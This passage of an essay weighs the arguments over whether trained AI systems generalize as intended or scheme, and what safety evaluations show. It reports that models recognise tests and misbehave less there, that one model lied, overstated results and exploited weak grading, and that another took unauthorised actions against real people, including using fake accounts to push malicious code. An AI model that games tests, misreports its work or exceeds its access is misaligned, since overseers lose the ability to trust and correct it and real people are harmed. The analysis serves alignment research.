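2. Its outputs on new inputs depend on those examples and on its inductive bias, which favors simple functions.
3. A simple function that fits the examples will do more of what the examples show.
4. The examples do not show the pursuit of a hidden aim.
5. Therefore the network probably has no hidden aims.

Davis's own conclusion was milder than step 5. He could not rule out that an agent might form inside a network, but he did not expect it by default.

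One of his examples was a system that learned to play Atari games. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table of the score to expect from each action in each situation. In Pong, the ball and paddles can be in too many positions to list, so researchers replaced the table with a network that estimates its entries. Calling the system a digital brain that taught itself to play suggests that it might want something, and describing it as a table with estimated entries removes that suggestion.

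Davis expected the danger to come from people who build agents on purpose. Suppose a system searches for actions that increase a bank balance and uses a network to predict the effect of each action. If theft increases the balance, an accurate network will predict that, and the system will steal. The harm comes from what the builders chose to have the network predict, even though the network generalizes as intended.

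The argument is weakest in moving from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. Programs that search and plan are also functions, and critics pointed out that a function that looks several moves ahead will predict good chess moves better than one that doesn't. Step 4 has also become less true since 2024. Developers now reward models for completing long tasks, so much of the training data shows a system pursuing an aim, though not a hidden one.

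### Countless systems that fit equally well

The opposing argument starts from what the examples leave open:

1. Many different systems would behave well on every training example.
2. Training responds only to behavior on the examples, so it cannot tell these systems apart.
3. Few of them want what the developers intended, and most want something else.
4. Therefore training will probably produce a system that wants something unintended.

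Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, concludes from human evolution that training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective in new circumstances. Much of this view's appeal comes from the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, but the humans it produced do not make that their goal. They use contraception, and South Korea's fertility rate has fallen below 0.8 children per woman.

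Evolution did select for one thing and produce minds that want another, but a single example is weak evidence of how often this happens. Davis also pointed out that a developer can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, which no animal breeder can do. Human desires did lead to children in the conditions under which they evolved. They led to children less reliably when those conditions changed, much as the CoinRun agent's habit of going right stopped leading to the coin.

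The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a version of the argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training to pursue some other aim later. Almost any long-term aim would give a system a reason to scheme, because developers would change a system that misbehaved. So there seem to be many more possible schemers than systems that behave well because they share the developers' aim. Carlsmith did not fully endorse this counting argument and preferred a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

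### The same count applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that this reasoning would also prove that neural networks cannot generalize. They considered a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit every example is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

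A function picked at random from those that fit the training sums would get about one unseen sum in 20,000 right. Only around one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions would get at least half of the unseen sums right. If training produced the most common kind of function, no network would learn to add, but this one generalized to new sums. The count also implies that larger networks should overfit more, which the double-descent experiments contradict.

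Training can also find functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding networks during training for wrong answers on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same problem reached 98.5%, even though bad solutions were close by.

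Belrose and Pope objected to using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favor one. The probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Listing one intended aim and one unintended aim gives a 50% chance of an unintended aim, while listing one intended aim and 999 unintended ones gives a 99.9% chance, even though the network is the same.

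They also doubted that a network stores its goal in a separate part that could vary while the rest stayed the same. In their view, a goal is a summary of behavior. The game agents give this some support, since a simple rule sometimes predicted their actions better than a goal did.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their reply to the counting argument does not justify such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. They would also need evidence that training disfavors schemers, which they only outlined.

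Overfitting is also easier to detect than successful scheming. An overfitted network gets test examples wrong, so engineers have had decades to discard the designs and training methods that overfit, whereas a successful schemer would pass the tests. Networks' ability to generalize shows that training has a strong inductive bias, but test scores could not have helped anyone adjust that bias to favor the intended aim over another that earns the same scores.

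### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. He said his own arguments had always been about parameter settings, many of which can compute the same function. More settings compute a simple function than a complex one, because a simple function leaves more parameters free.

For example, suppose a network is a 1,000-bit program. If a rule for addition takes up 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs follow the rule. If a table of the training examples takes up 600 bits, only 400 are left, so 2^400 programs memorize the examples. Rule-following programs outnumber memorizing ones by 2^500 to one, so the count now correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

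By the same count, the most common aim among programs is the one that takes the fewest bits to specify. If the intended aim takes 150 bits and an unintended one takes 50, 2^100 times as many programs have the unintended aim as the intended one, and the reverse is true if the figures are swapped.

Nobody knows these figures for a real network. Hubinger acknowledged that the argument relies on assumptions that could well be wrong, but he considered this style of reasoning sound. Alex Turner, who had earlier published theorems about power-seeking, replied that researchers do not understand parameter settings well enough to count them, so the argument provides almost no evidence. His claim was about models trained mainly on text with light further training, and he explicitly excluded systems trained to act as autonomous agents. His objection therefore covers less of current practice than it did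 in 2024.

### Whether a preference for simple functions settles it

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A defender of the book compared possible AI systems to irregular shapes that all pass the same test, and argued that training could produce almost any of them.

Davis objected that the comparison leaves out inductive bias. If training strongly prefers simple functions, the shapes are not equally likely. He cited evidence that training is more regular than the book suggests. Researchers can often connect the solutions from two training runs by a path of low loss, and networks trained on different data can learn representations so similar that one network can use another's. Davis also asked how current methods could work if the results were so unpredictable. Developers customize language models using ratings from other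 models, and mostly get the behavior they want.

The book's defenders answered that a preference for simple functions does not make the result safe. The simplest function that fits the data may look strange to a person, and nobody knows how to choose data so that the simplest fit is a system that values human well-being. They thought the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build such systems.

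Because training prefers simple functions, it is not equally likely to produce every system that fits the training data. But the simplest system that fits may still have an unintended aim, as the simple rule "go right" did. Davis largely accepted this. He wrote that defenders of the book need to explain whether the simplest function is misaligned, and he agreed that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous. But he expected a different kind of failure, in which models learn exactly what they are rewarded for and the reward measures the wrong thing.

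The evidence on regularity is mixed. Davis's examples concern loss and representations, and the smooth relationships between models' losses on different texts also support him. But networks that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently on particular unfamiliar tasks, as the Pythia models did. Two runs of the same training could therefore produce networks with nearly identical test results that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

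### Deployment as extrapolation

The curve-fitting view can also be a reason to worry. An essay that treats alignment as function fitting compares releasing an AI system to extending a line beyond its data. A metal spring stretches in proportion to the force on it until the force exceeds the spring's elastic range. Measurements taken below that point lie on a straight line and give no sign of the change. An engineer knows where to stop trusting the line from other knowledge about springs.

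If someone added the elastic range to a model's training data, the same problem would return for whatever the larger dataset leaves out. On this account, cooperative behavior inside a closed test environment doesn't guarantee cooperative behavior outside it, just as measurements below the limit don't guarantee what happens above it.

The essay also argues that, without some extra assumption, good behavior in training does not even make good behavior elsewhere more likely. The logic is correct, but experiments can test the extra assumption. Accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data almost exactly for many natural shifts in photographs, but not for tissue images from a new hospital. A developer would need to know which of these cases releasing a model resembles.

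A model with good average test results can still be unsafe after a distribution shift, though the fitted-function argument makes it tempting to treat those results as evidence of safety. Suppose a model misbehaves only in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 100,000 test cases but one in 100 cases in use. A test of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no such cases. The model could get a perfect score and then, without changing, misbehave 10,000 times in every million uses because the situation comes up more often.

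The counting argument can lead to a different mistake, treating ignorance about how a model will generalize as evidence that it will generalize badly. The defenders' point about the burden of proof can justify caution when a failure would be catastrophic, but it does not show that failure is likely. An engineer can similarly refuse to open an untested bridge without believing it will collapse.

### Tests that the model recognizes

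Both mistakes affect how people read current safety tests. An alignment evaluation gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs such tests on models before release. In one of them, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help overseers catch misbehavior are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

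Models from more than one company can recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do.

If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, the tests are a different distribution from the one that matters. Let t be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and u the share of cases in ordinary use that it treats as tests. Let b₁ be how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and b₀ how often it misbehaves otherwise. If nothing else differs between tests and use, then

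misbehavior in use − misbehavior in tests = (t − u) × (b₀ − b₁)

The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from use (t = u) or if it behaves the same either way (b₀ = b₁). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls the second condition evaluation invariance.

The 96% figure concerns only t, and it is at best an upper limit, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The figure also does not cover how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, the tests would not be a different distribution from ordinary use in this respect.

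Anthropic has a more relevant measure. As cheema explains, the company looks inside the model for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But it gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, estimated the effect for a related model. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behavior. This reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

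These numbers can illustrate how large the gap might be. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 34% otherwise, and it takes 96% of tests and 10% of ordinary cases to be tests. It would then cheat in about 8% of tests and 31% of ordinary cases. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different models and the 10% is invented. The experiment was small and covered one environment, and its author calls the results tentative. The added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

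Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 on most of the tests designed to catch cheating, but peralice found that it lied, overstated its results and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did on a more ordinary task with exploitable flaws. One possible explanation is that "looks like a test" works as a spurious feature. If developers penalize cheating mostly in situations that look like tests, then the rules "never cheat" and "don't cheat in tests" fit the training data almost equally well.

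### When a model mistakes real people for a simulation

A model can also treat real situations as tests, which may make it behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

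Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If believing that nobody is real makes a model more willing to attack, b₁ is higher than b₀, and a test that the model recognizes as a test will overstate how often it misbehaves in use.

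However, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief about the simulation cannot explain all of its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in the same kind of exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. The test results alone cannot settle this because, in the formula, better training lowers both b₀ and b₁, while better recognition of tests can lower the measured rate without changing b₀.

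### What each framing would recommend

Someone who thinks of a model as a fitted function would try to make tests and training more like ordinary use by building tests from records of real tasks, removing clues that a situation is artificial, and rewarding the same behavior whether or not a situation looks like a test. They would also read the training data for unwanted patterns. Reading it is not enough, though, because the experiments on narrow fine-tuning showed that even experts can miss a dataset's side effects.

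Someone persuaded by the counting argument would put less trust in the tests a model passes, because a scheming model would try to pass them too. They would examine the model's internal activity and limit what it can do in case it is untrustworthy. Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* go further and want an international treaty to pause development.

Passing tests can be useful evidence against scheming if the model fails to recognize some of them as tests. Suppose a schemer recognizes 96% of tests and passes those, but fails half of the rest. It would pass any one test 98% of the time, but it would pass 100 tests in a row only 13% of the time if its mistakes were independent. They might not be, since 100 tests by the same team could all contain the same clue that the model is being tested.

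The two framings also lead to different readings of a developer's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. It relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Independent testing provides some further reassurance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four Claude models, and also studied whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment.

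On the curve-fitting view, experience with earlier models is good evidence about a new model to the extent that the new model, its training and its uses resemble the old ones. On the counting argument, evidence is useful only if it would have looked different if the model were a schemer. Anthropic lists a limitation that corresponds to each concern: a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

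Both framings support experiments that change only whether the model believes it is being tested. Adding a line to the prompt is a crude way to do this, because the line may also act as an instruction. Researchers could instead alter the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. If behavior changed a lot, developers could not assume that test scores predict behavior outside tests. If behavior did not change, a well-fitted model and a scheming model that had hidden its aims could look the same, unless researchers had confirmed that the intervention altered what the model believed.
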